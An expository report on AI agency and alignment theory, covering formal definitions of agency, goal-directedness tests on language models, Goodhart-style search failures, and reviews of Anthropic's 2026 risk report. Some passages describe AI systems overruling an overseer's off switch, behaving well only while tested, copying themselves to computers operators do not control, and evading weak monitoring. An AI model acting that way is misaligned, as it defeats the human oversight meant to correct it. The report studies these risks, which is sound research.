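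An experiment would have to vary something other than the request to separate the models. For example, experimenters could break the button in a grid world and charge the agent a coin to repair it, or make the overseer wrong more often. An agent trained on the off-switch game should pay for the repair when waiting is worth more than a coin, and should defer less as the overseer's error rate rises. A neutral agent should never pay, and the error rate should not affect whether it stops.

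## Definitions of agency that agree on people and rocks

Models of corrigibility assume there is an agent to correct. A definition of agency should identify which systems those models apply to, but people and rocks are little help in choosing one, because every serious definition includes people and excludes rocks. Three formal definitions, all with authors at the AI company DeepMind, classify thermostats differently, even though they start from the same idea by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

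### Predicting a system from its goals

According to Dennett, we can explain the same system in several ways. The physical stance predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. On this view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to win can guess many of its moves without reading its code. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why this stance is less useful for a falling stone. We could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

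Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer records the system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. There are many explanations of each kind, so the observer averages over them, giving more weight to those that were more plausible beforehand. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

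P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D),

where G is the probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device explanations give to it.

One way to set the weights is by description length, giving an explanation of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If a 10-bit goal and a 12-bit rule both fit the behaviour perfectly, and no other explanation fits, the odds are 4 to 1 that the system is an agent, which is a probability of 80%.

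In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained four balloons, each a possible goal. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanations made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanations did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanations made its path more than 100 million times as probable as the agent explanations did. The triangle was still classified as an agent when it moved inefficiently, taking 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

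On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The calculation gave a probability of nearly 1 that it was an agent, but only because the agent explanations allowed for a change of goal. If each agent had to keep a single goal, the calculation would have favoured the device explanations by a factor of about a trillion. That requirement would also classify a person who changes her mind on the way to the shops as a device.

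### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it can classify luck as purpose. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does the job as well as possible, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

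The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it a 0.3 chance. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now gives the mouse a 0.7 chance, and a mouse that switches to going left has adapted.

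A further check tests whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice achieves. The experimenter stops the choice from affecting where the mouse ends up, then moves the cheese. If the choice still changes, something other than its consequences must be responsible. A similar check separates ends from means. Once the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

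Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system under certain assumptions. Two of these assumptions are demanding. Every agent must always choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change how each part of the system works, with the agents aware of each change.

### Doing better than chance

Noticing a change is hard to define, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid it by going back to prediction. They also replace the yes/no verdict with a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. An observer first chooses a goal and a variable that might be the system's decision. For every level of success at the goal, the observer then works out the most random policy that would reach that level on average, because a less random policy would build in extra assumptions about the system.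 Finally, the observer takes whichever of these policies predicts the system best and compares it with guessing. For one decision with n options,

goal-directedness = average of log₂ q(a | s) − log₂(1/n),

where a is the action the system takes in situation s, and q is the probability that the best-predicting policy gives to that action.

If there are two actions and the system picks the one that serves the goal 90% of the time, the best-predicting policy also picks it 90% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Guessing gives log₂(1/2) = −1. The system's goal-directedness is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A system that always picks the right action scores 1 bit, and one that picks it half the time scores 0.

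MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. The evidence adds up over decisions, so ten separate choices of this kind give 5.3 bits, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 40. A system that picks the wrong action 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, since avoiding a goal is as predictable as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score.

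A system that cannot affect a goal scores zero for it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Wandering and searching for cheese look the same there, so a mouse that badly wants cheese gets the same score as one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean the goal is absent.

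An observer who doesn't know the goal can search through many possible goals and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on agents that moved optimally around a 40-square grid. As the goal region grew from one square to four, the score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (using natural logarithms), because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 35. The agents always went to the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal fitted their behaviour better than the real one. Rajcic and Søgaard regard such ambiguity as a general problem. Someone who wins a tennis match by a wide margin may have wanted simply to win, or to win by a wide margin.

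### Five cases that separate the definitions

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues' method gives it a probability near 50% of being an agent, because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the heater cooled the room instead. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled rooms, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

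The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off the maximum score of 1 bit per decision. The thermostat keeps that score after its heater is reversed, because its choices are now always wrong and so just as predictable from its goal. This measure compares the goal's predictions with chance, which they easily beat, while the agent/device method compares them with those of a short mechanical rule, which predicts the thermostat at least as well.

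Suppose someone records what a skilled agent does in every situation and builds a machine that looks up the recorded action. The machine behaves exactly like the agent, so any definition that considers only behaviour must treat them alike. Orseau and colleagues similarly accept treating the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an agent, though it can choose moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the lookup machine is not an agent, because it would act the same way even if its actions had different effects.

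These definitions classify most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to earn more reward, in the same way. The training process is an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained network generally is not, because its weights are frozen. Language models are harder to classify. Their weights are usually frozen during use too, but a user can tell a model that two buttons have been swapped, and it may then press the other one. The message is just another input, and the model's rule for turning inputs into outputs has not changed, even though the model appears to adapt. The same is arguably true of a person who reads a notice about the buttons. Whether a frozen language model counts as an agent therefore depends on whether we treat the message as making the model aware of the change or as part of the situation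 it responds to.

A company that sets prices for profit is an agent on all four definitions, as long as the goal of profit predicts its prices well. Counting the agents inside it is harder. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues assumes that different agents have different goals, so it wrongly merges a human and a robot who share one. It would presumably also merge employees who all cared only about the company's profit. If employees have separate goals, each one's best choice may depend on what the others will do. Rajcic and Søgaard use an example of two mice chasing one piece of cheese to show that this quickly becomes hard to compute, because the work required by one standard method grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Agency may therefore be easier to measure in the company as a whole than in the people in it.

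The last case is a language model playing a character. Suppose it is assigned the role of a salesman who pushes petrol cars in half of its conversations and one who pushes electric cars in the other half, and it recommends the assigned kind 90% of the time. Over all the conversations, a preference for one kind of car predicts the model's recommendations no better than chance, so the model scores 0 for that goal. It scores 0.53 bits for the goal "recommend the kind named in the prompt". MacDermott and colleagues note that the measure has to include the instruction for systems that take instructions. But within the petrol conversations, the goal of selling petrol cars also scores 0.53 bits. The character's goal within one conversation therefore differs from the model's goal across all of them.

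| Case | Goals are useful for prediction (Dennett) | Agent or device | Adapts to different effects | Goal beats chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | borderline | about 50% | no, unless we include its designers | maximum score |
| Lookup table copied from an agent | same as the agent | same as the agent | no, unless we include the copying | same as the agent |
| Game-playing network with frozen weights | yes | agent | no, unless we include the training | high score |
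| Company that sets prices for profit | yes | agent, if profit predicts better than a rule | yes | high score |
| Language model playing a character | yes, within a conversation | agent, within a conversation | depends on how we treat what it is told | depends on whether the goal mentions the prompt |

### Where the boundary goes

Many of these verdicts depend on how someone models the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and calls a full set of such choices a reference frame.

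The boundary is the clearest example. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that when someone feels their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world. This choice can greatly change the mouse's score. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side, and always tries to go towards it, but slips the wrong way 25% of the time. If the boundary goes around the mouse alone, its decision is the direction it tries to go, and it scores 1 bit. If the boundary also includes the ice, the decision is the direction the mouse actually moves, which is towards the cheese only 75% of the time, and the score drops to 0.19 bits.

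The other three conditions involve similar choices. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its own fall, but Abel and colleagues note that formal methods for finding the source of an action depend on which causal variables the model includes. Almost anything has a goal if we define goals loosely enough. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed policy, such as the frozen language model's, adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, though the policy itself never changes.

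Even the agreement about rocks depends on sensible modelling. Suppose someone treats the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision with eight options, only one of which blocks the flow completely. Since the rock "chose" the best option, the formula gives it a goal-directedness of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is higher than the thermostat's score for one decision. Nobody would model a rock this way, but only because we already know, independently of the formula, that rocks do not choose their size.

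The amount of detail in a model can also change how many agents it contains. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to an actor-critic system, in which one part of a program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor only follows the critic's predictions, while the critic is trained to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

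The modeller must also specify which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. MacDermott and colleagues show that the mouse's situation can be drawn with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, and that the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. Their own measure gives the same score either way, but it depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. For this reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

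Boundaries are a problem in decision theory too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a video-game player, who acts on the game only through a controller and sees it only on a screen, with a robot that is part of its own world and has no such clear inputs and outputs. Each of two identical robots might think it controls one body or both, depending on what it counts as itself. Under functional decision theory (FDT), each in effect controls both, because the theory treats the agent as an algorithm, and both robots run the same one.

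Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Even if they are right, agency can be real and still depend on the frame. A passenger's speed also depends on the frame, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's speed relative to the train into speed relative to the ground. No known rule converts a verdict about a thermostat alone into a verdict about the thermostat and its designers. Until somebody finds one, a claim that a system is an agent should include the boundary, variables and possible goals on which it depends.

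### Measurements on language models

Tests on language models have to separate how much a system pursues a goal from how good it is at reaching it. A weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

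In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a typical error of about 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only job, and used simulations to work out how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

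They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when the height was only a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

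Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because the models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that it measures something stable. But it tests only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might skip measurements for the sake of brevity. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes a verdict of "not fully goal-directed" ambiguous.

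In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, could navigate grids described in text. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change the results. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach the goal square. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

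When the researchers then removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, down from 100%. This resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, since fetching the key no longer helped the model reach the goal. The model's weights were frozen, but it mostly stopped fetching the key because the grid in its prompt showed no door. It did not adapt completely, though, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the useless key. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

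Those two-route grids also show why ability matters. Without the key, only 74.3% of the model's moves were optimal. If exactly one of four moves were always best and errors were spread evenly over the other three, MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give about 0.77 bits per move, compared with 1.88 bits in the grids with a door. The model was probably worse at finding the way rather than less directed toward the goal.

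Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look aimless on the real grid may make sense on the model's version of it. Such evidence could also help identify a system that behaves well only because it is under test. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that internal evidence does not resolve ambiguity about goals, because telling a goal from a slightly more specific one is just as hard with a classifier as it is by observing the system from outside.

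### Rivals or tools for different questions

Many of these disagreements disappear when we apply the test for real rivals from the start of this report and state the question each verdict answers. A goal can predict what a frozen game-playing network does even if the network would not adapt if its actions had different effects. Someone who wants to forecast an AI system's behaviour under familiar conditions needs to know how well a goal predicts it. An engineer who has blocked one route to a harmful outcome needs to know whether the system will look for another, which a lookup table would never do.

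The three formal definitions compete as interpretations of Dennett. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure is closer to Dennett's view than the causal test is, because it treats goals as hypotheses that help with prediction and allows for degrees of agency. The thermostat is evidence against this claim, because their measure can score it above a chess program. A thermostat that makes one correct decision a minute scores 1,440 bits in a day, while a chess program that always finds the single best of 30 moves scores only about 196 bits in a 40-move game. Dividing by the maximum possible score does not help, because both would then get 100%. The method of Orseau and colleagues matches Dennett's view of the thermostat better, because it tests whether a simple rule would do as well.

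No definition is best overall by these criteria. Dennett's original idea has the broadest domain but leaves borderline cases to the observer's judgement. The agent/device method needs only a record of behaviour, while the goal-directedness measure requires access to the environment to try out other policies. The causal test requires the most, since someone has to alter the system's surroundings and see what changes, but it is the only one that can distinguish an agent from a perfect copy of its past behaviour. It is also the most unified, because the same experiments show whether a system is an agent and what its goals are.

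All three formal definitions have adjustable parts that matter in just the disputed cases. The agent/device method needs prior weights for rules and goals, and changing the language could easily reverse a two-bit difference. The goal-directedness measure needs a list of possible goals. In the causal test, including the process that created the system reverses the verdict in three of the table's five rows. If a defender makes that choice after hearing which verdict people prefer, matching that verdict gives the definition little support.

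MacDermott and colleagues suggest that their measure could be applied to altered environments, which would bring it closer to the causal test. For example, an observer could infer a system's goal under normal conditions, swap the effects of its two actions, and check whether the goal still predicts its actions. If the system originally served the goal 90% of the time and adapts fully to the swap, the prediction is still 0.53 bits better than chance. If it keeps choosing the same actions as before, the prediction is about 2 bits worse than chance.

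Such a measure would still require a boundary around the system, but the purpose can sometimes determine where it goes. If a developer retrains a model every few months, the training process may get around a blocked route even if no single version of the model could. An engineer can test the current version alone if the block only needs to last for an afternoon, but has to count the training process as part of the system if it needs to last for years.

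## When a framework that is correct within its range is good enough

Newtonian mechanics is false, but engineers rely on it. Its formula for the kinetic energy of a body with mass m and speed v is ½mv². According to special relativity, the true value is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²). The Newtonian value is always too low, by a percentage that depends only on the speed.

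| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Newtonian kinetic energy is too low by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 69% |

At low speeds the error is about ¾ × (v/c)². For an airliner, this is less than one part in a trillion. Someone who can tolerate a 1% error can use the formula up to about 11.5% of light speed.

A framework's range of validity is the part of its domain in which its results are correct, or wrong by no more than a stated amount. A known error bound makes a false theory safe to use within that range. If the error is at most 0.75% and a design can tolerate 5%, the simpler formula is accurate enough for the engineer to use.

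The description of the range has to include everything that can cause an error. The electron in a hydrogen atom moves at less than 1% of light speed, so relativity changes its energy very little, but Newton's mechanics still fails there because of quantum effects. The error formula also came from relativity, the theory that replaced Newton's. Before relativity, physicists could report that Newton's laws worked at the speeds they had tested, but they could not calculate how wrong the laws would be at much higher speeds. People who use alignment frameworks can likewise report which tested cases a framework gets right, but they still cannot calculate how wrong it would be far outside those cases.

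### What the alignment frameworks lack

Newton's formula is accurate enough below a certain speed, and we can measure speed and calculate the error at any speed below that limit. The error grows gradually, so small discrepancies give some warning, and there is usually time to redo the calculation with the better theory. With alignment frameworks, we are much less able to locate the limit, calculate the error or notice it in time to correct it.

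The off-switch game has a limit, because the robot defers only if its overseer is less likely to be wrong than it is. Whether it defers therefore depends on its beliefs, which nobody can reliably read from a trained network. Nayebi's ranked objectives come with an error bound, but using it requires knowing how large the scoring errors are, and errors on tested cases may be a poor guide to errors on a new kind of case. Functional decision theory has no settled verdict when two procedures are only partly alike, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how alike they are.

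Verdicts about what to do can also change abruptly. The error in Newtonian mechanics is only slightly larger at 11% of light speed than at 10%. But a robot with an off switch might defer to an overseer who errs 39% of the time and overrule one who errs 41% of the time, with no small discrepancies beforehand for anyone to notice.

How much warning people need depends on how quickly the damage comes. If operators test a system every week and need two weeks to retrain it, a fault that appears just after a test can last for three weeks. That may be tolerable if the system is misfiling invoices, but not if it can copy itself to computers its operators don't control.

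### How a search finds the exceptions

John Wentworth argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that a powerful AI system will not stay within the conditions its designers tested. The essay defends agent foundations, the study of basic questions such as what a goal is and how an agent can model a world larger than itself. It begins with a simple plan to label outcomes as good or bad and train a system to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label a bad outcome as good, and the system may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere.

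Neither fault looks serious at first, because the system behaves roughly as intended in familiar conditions. Both get worse under optimisation pressure, because a search for outcomes that score highly on a measure tends to find the places where the measure is wrong. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number it produced, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for total weight.

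Suppose a measure scores all but one plan in a million correctly, but gives top scores to the exceptions, which are disastrous. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of picking an exception. With 10 million plans, they are almost certain to pick one. To keep the chance below 1%, they can compare at most about 10,000 plans.

That limit is a measurable range of validity, but it applies only to a blind search. A system that can work out where the measure is weak needs far fewer tries. Testers would also need about three million random trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the exception rate is below one in a million.

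The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan. Researchers would detect structure as a model acquires it in training, and use that structure to predict the model's behaviour from its internal workings. They would then estimate the probability of catastrophic failure over a specified range of inputs, and train the model to lower that estimate. Because this training optimises against the estimate, it might produce models whose risk the method understates.

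An approximate measure causes these failures when its error bound holds only for plans that people have tried. A search for high scores then favors untried plans whose scores are too high. If the measure is instead within one point of the truth for every possible plan, choosing the plan with the highest score loses at most two points, however long the search. The chosen plan might be worth one point less than its score, and the best alternative one point more than its own.

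### Zero correlation and zero information

Wentworth's remedy is to find mathematical concepts that hold up under any amount of search. In his example, engineers want to be sure that the radio signals leaking from a device reveal nothing about the secret signals inside it. Zero correlation between the two would not guarantee this, because correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two quantities.

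Let the leaked signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the secret Y be X². An eavesdropper can always learn Y by squaring X. But the correlation between X and Y is zero, because X and X × Y = X³ both average zero, so the best straight-line prediction of Y is the same whatever X is.

Mutual information does not have this flaw. It is the average of the quantity that Myrvold uses to measure how much one fact says about another, and it is zero only if learning X never changes the probabilities for Y. In this example X determines Y, so the mutual information equals all the uncertainty in Y:

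(1/3) × log₂ 3 + (2/3) × log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Without the signal, an eavesdropper's best strategy is to always guess that Y is 1, which is right two thirds of the time. If the mutual information were zero, no calculation on X could improve on that. Wentworth concludes that not every measure must eventually fail under pressure.

The guarantee covers only the signals that the engineers considered. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and the device's power use is a random bit independent of the secret. The radio signal matches the power use when the secret is 0 and differs from it when the secret is 1. An eavesdropper learns nothing from either signal alone but can find the secret by comparing the two.

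Measurement also can't show that the mutual information is exactly zero. Two independent fair coins, tossed three times each, might both land heads, heads, tails. An estimate of the mutual information from those tosses alone would also be 0.92 bits. Engineers have to argue for independence from how the device works, for example by showing what its shielding blocks. With a robust concept, they therefore know what they need to prove and which assumptions to check, but an attacker can still look for a false assumption.

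Wentworth concedes that people sometimes get things right before they have a theory. Markets and reputations led manufacturers to produce good nails long before economists had a mathematical account of either, and one kind of encryption was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also made disastrous mistakes with markets and encryption. He fears mistakes in alignment will look fine at first and nobody will notice them in time.

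### The case for tools that work for now

Some safety properties don't face a determined search for flaws. A spy wants to read the secret signal, but a warehouse robot that loses nothing by stopping has no reason to look for ways around its stop button. If a system's goals include keeping its safeguards working, its search may even find faults that people can repair. However, people often don't know whether a system has that goal.

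In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that, on the vast majority of inputs, current systems reasonably balance what developers and users intend. If that is true now, he puts the chance that it will last until early superintelligence at about 80%. But he believes the remaining inputs could still leave more than a 10% risk of catastrophe.

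Rare failures matter more as use grows. A system that fails on one input in a million fails about once every three years at 1,000 inputs a day, and 1,000 times a day at a billion. But Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare failures make such systems more likely. On that view, a tool that works on nearly all inputs protects against much of the danger, unless it merely hides a consistent bad goal.

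Another defence of imperfect tools is that they only have to last until something better is available. Halberstadt (2026) makes this case in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, where prosaic alignment means adapting today's training methods instead of first solving the theory. He doubts that these methods will work on a superintelligence produced by AI systems improving themselves. But he sees no theoretical solution close by, and he says that AI with only prosaic alignment has already proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing too much harm. If later systems can solve alignment too, the current methods need only keep those systems safe and trustworthy enough to do the work.

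The example shows that AI can solve very hard theoretical problems, but mathematicians had already agreed on what to prove, and a computer can check a proof step by step. No comparable test exists for a theory of corrigibility, because people would still have to decide whether a proved theorem describes the system they have built and the behaviour they want. Halberstadt partly recognises this when he says that theorists should now focus on asking the right questions, so that AI systems can work on precise mathematical problems.

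Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) also describes the case against this approach. If companies will not release a model until it is aligned, methods that make current models usable will speed the companies up without making later models safer. These methods may also prevent a minor accident that would have persuaded people to pause. Halberstadt thinks it is naive to expect companies to slow down without these methods, because the companies would use quick fixes that fail disastrously in unfamiliar cases. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how companies would behave, which no framework in this report can predict.

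### Experiments and theorems

Researchers also disagree about whether agent foundations (AF) should depend on experiments. The title of a 12 June 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work appears, called "AF needs empirical grounding" a "meaningless valley of compromise". Another post five days later was titled "Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations".

A compromise between theory and experiment could satisfy nobody. Someone who expects future systems to resemble current ones will want experiments first and may see little use for the theory. Someone who expects them to be very different will doubt that we can learn much about them from experiments on current systems, like a physicist who wants to know about bodies near light speed but has data only on cannonballs.

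Wentworth writes that the real test of a robust concept is to show, by both experiment and mathematics, that systems that fit the definition also have the other properties people expect. Force passed a test of this kind. A stretched spring gives one way to measure force, but physicists trust the concept in new situations largely because experiments keep confirming that force equals mass times acceleration.

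Experiments on current AI systems can test some of the assumptions behind a theorem. For example, researchers could repeat Cullen and colleagues' test of Thornley's proposal on larger models. But an experiment cannot show whether a person should take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. It is therefore sensible to demand empirical grounding for models of corrigibility and for many claims about agency, but not for all of decision theory.

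### A safety judgement that rests on limited capability

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the risks from its own models. The report states, among other claims about misalignment, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

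In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence implied. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

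An argument from limited capability is especially useful to someone who cannot choose between frameworks, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whether or not it counts as an agent and whichever framework for corrigibility describes it best. But the argument works only up to some level of capability, so anyone using it needs to know what that level is and how close the latest model is to it.

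METR's other work shows how hard this is. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate several-week frontier research projects, partly because the model chose poorly what to measure and which information to prioritise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

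Companies use early warning thresholds to notice when a model is approaching a dangerous level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A conclusion can also be right when the argument for it is weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the company's "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the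 research in question.

Faster AI progress leaves less time to replace a safety argument before it fails. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A safety argument that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at the new one, with a range of four to nine months. A better argument that takes eight months to develop would probably arrive too late.

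Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for a few months. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. More people could then look for mistakes in the reasoning, though this would not supply an error bound.

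### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned system

People often delegate to others who do not share all their aims, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse when it makes sense to delegate to an AI system. This depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and which decisions it will face.

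In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she opens it. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before choosing. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed whenever −5 and 3 remained possible, and Alice would get 2.33 on average. But half the time Bob values opening the box at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less. If he chooses, Alice gets only 1.92 on average, so she should choose for herself.

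A smaller bias would have done no harm. When −5 and 3 remain, the box is worth −1 on average, so Bob opens it by mistake only if his bias is above 1. When −5 and 8 remain, it is worth 1.5, so he leaves it closed by mistake only if his bias is below −1.5. In this problem, the acceptable misalignment is any bias between −1.5 and 1, because Bob's choices stay the same and Alice still gets 2.33.

That tolerance disappears if Bob might face any possible problem. Even with a bias of only 0.5, he will open a box that certainly contains −0.4, and a similar box exists for every bias, however small. Herrmann and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if learning its beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences. Wentworth's worry about search also applies, because a search through enough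 problems will find the ones where a small difference matters.

Delegating decisions on a narrow set of problems requires much less agreement. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and may be able to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. An overcautious forecaster says 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. If the ticket costs 45 cents, the forecaster buys it only when it will rain, which earns Alice 27.5 cents on average, compared with 5 cents if she always buys it herself. At every other price, she does at least as well by delegating. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and the forecaster says 60%, Alice would want to buy it, because she would know it will rain, and the forecaster would not.

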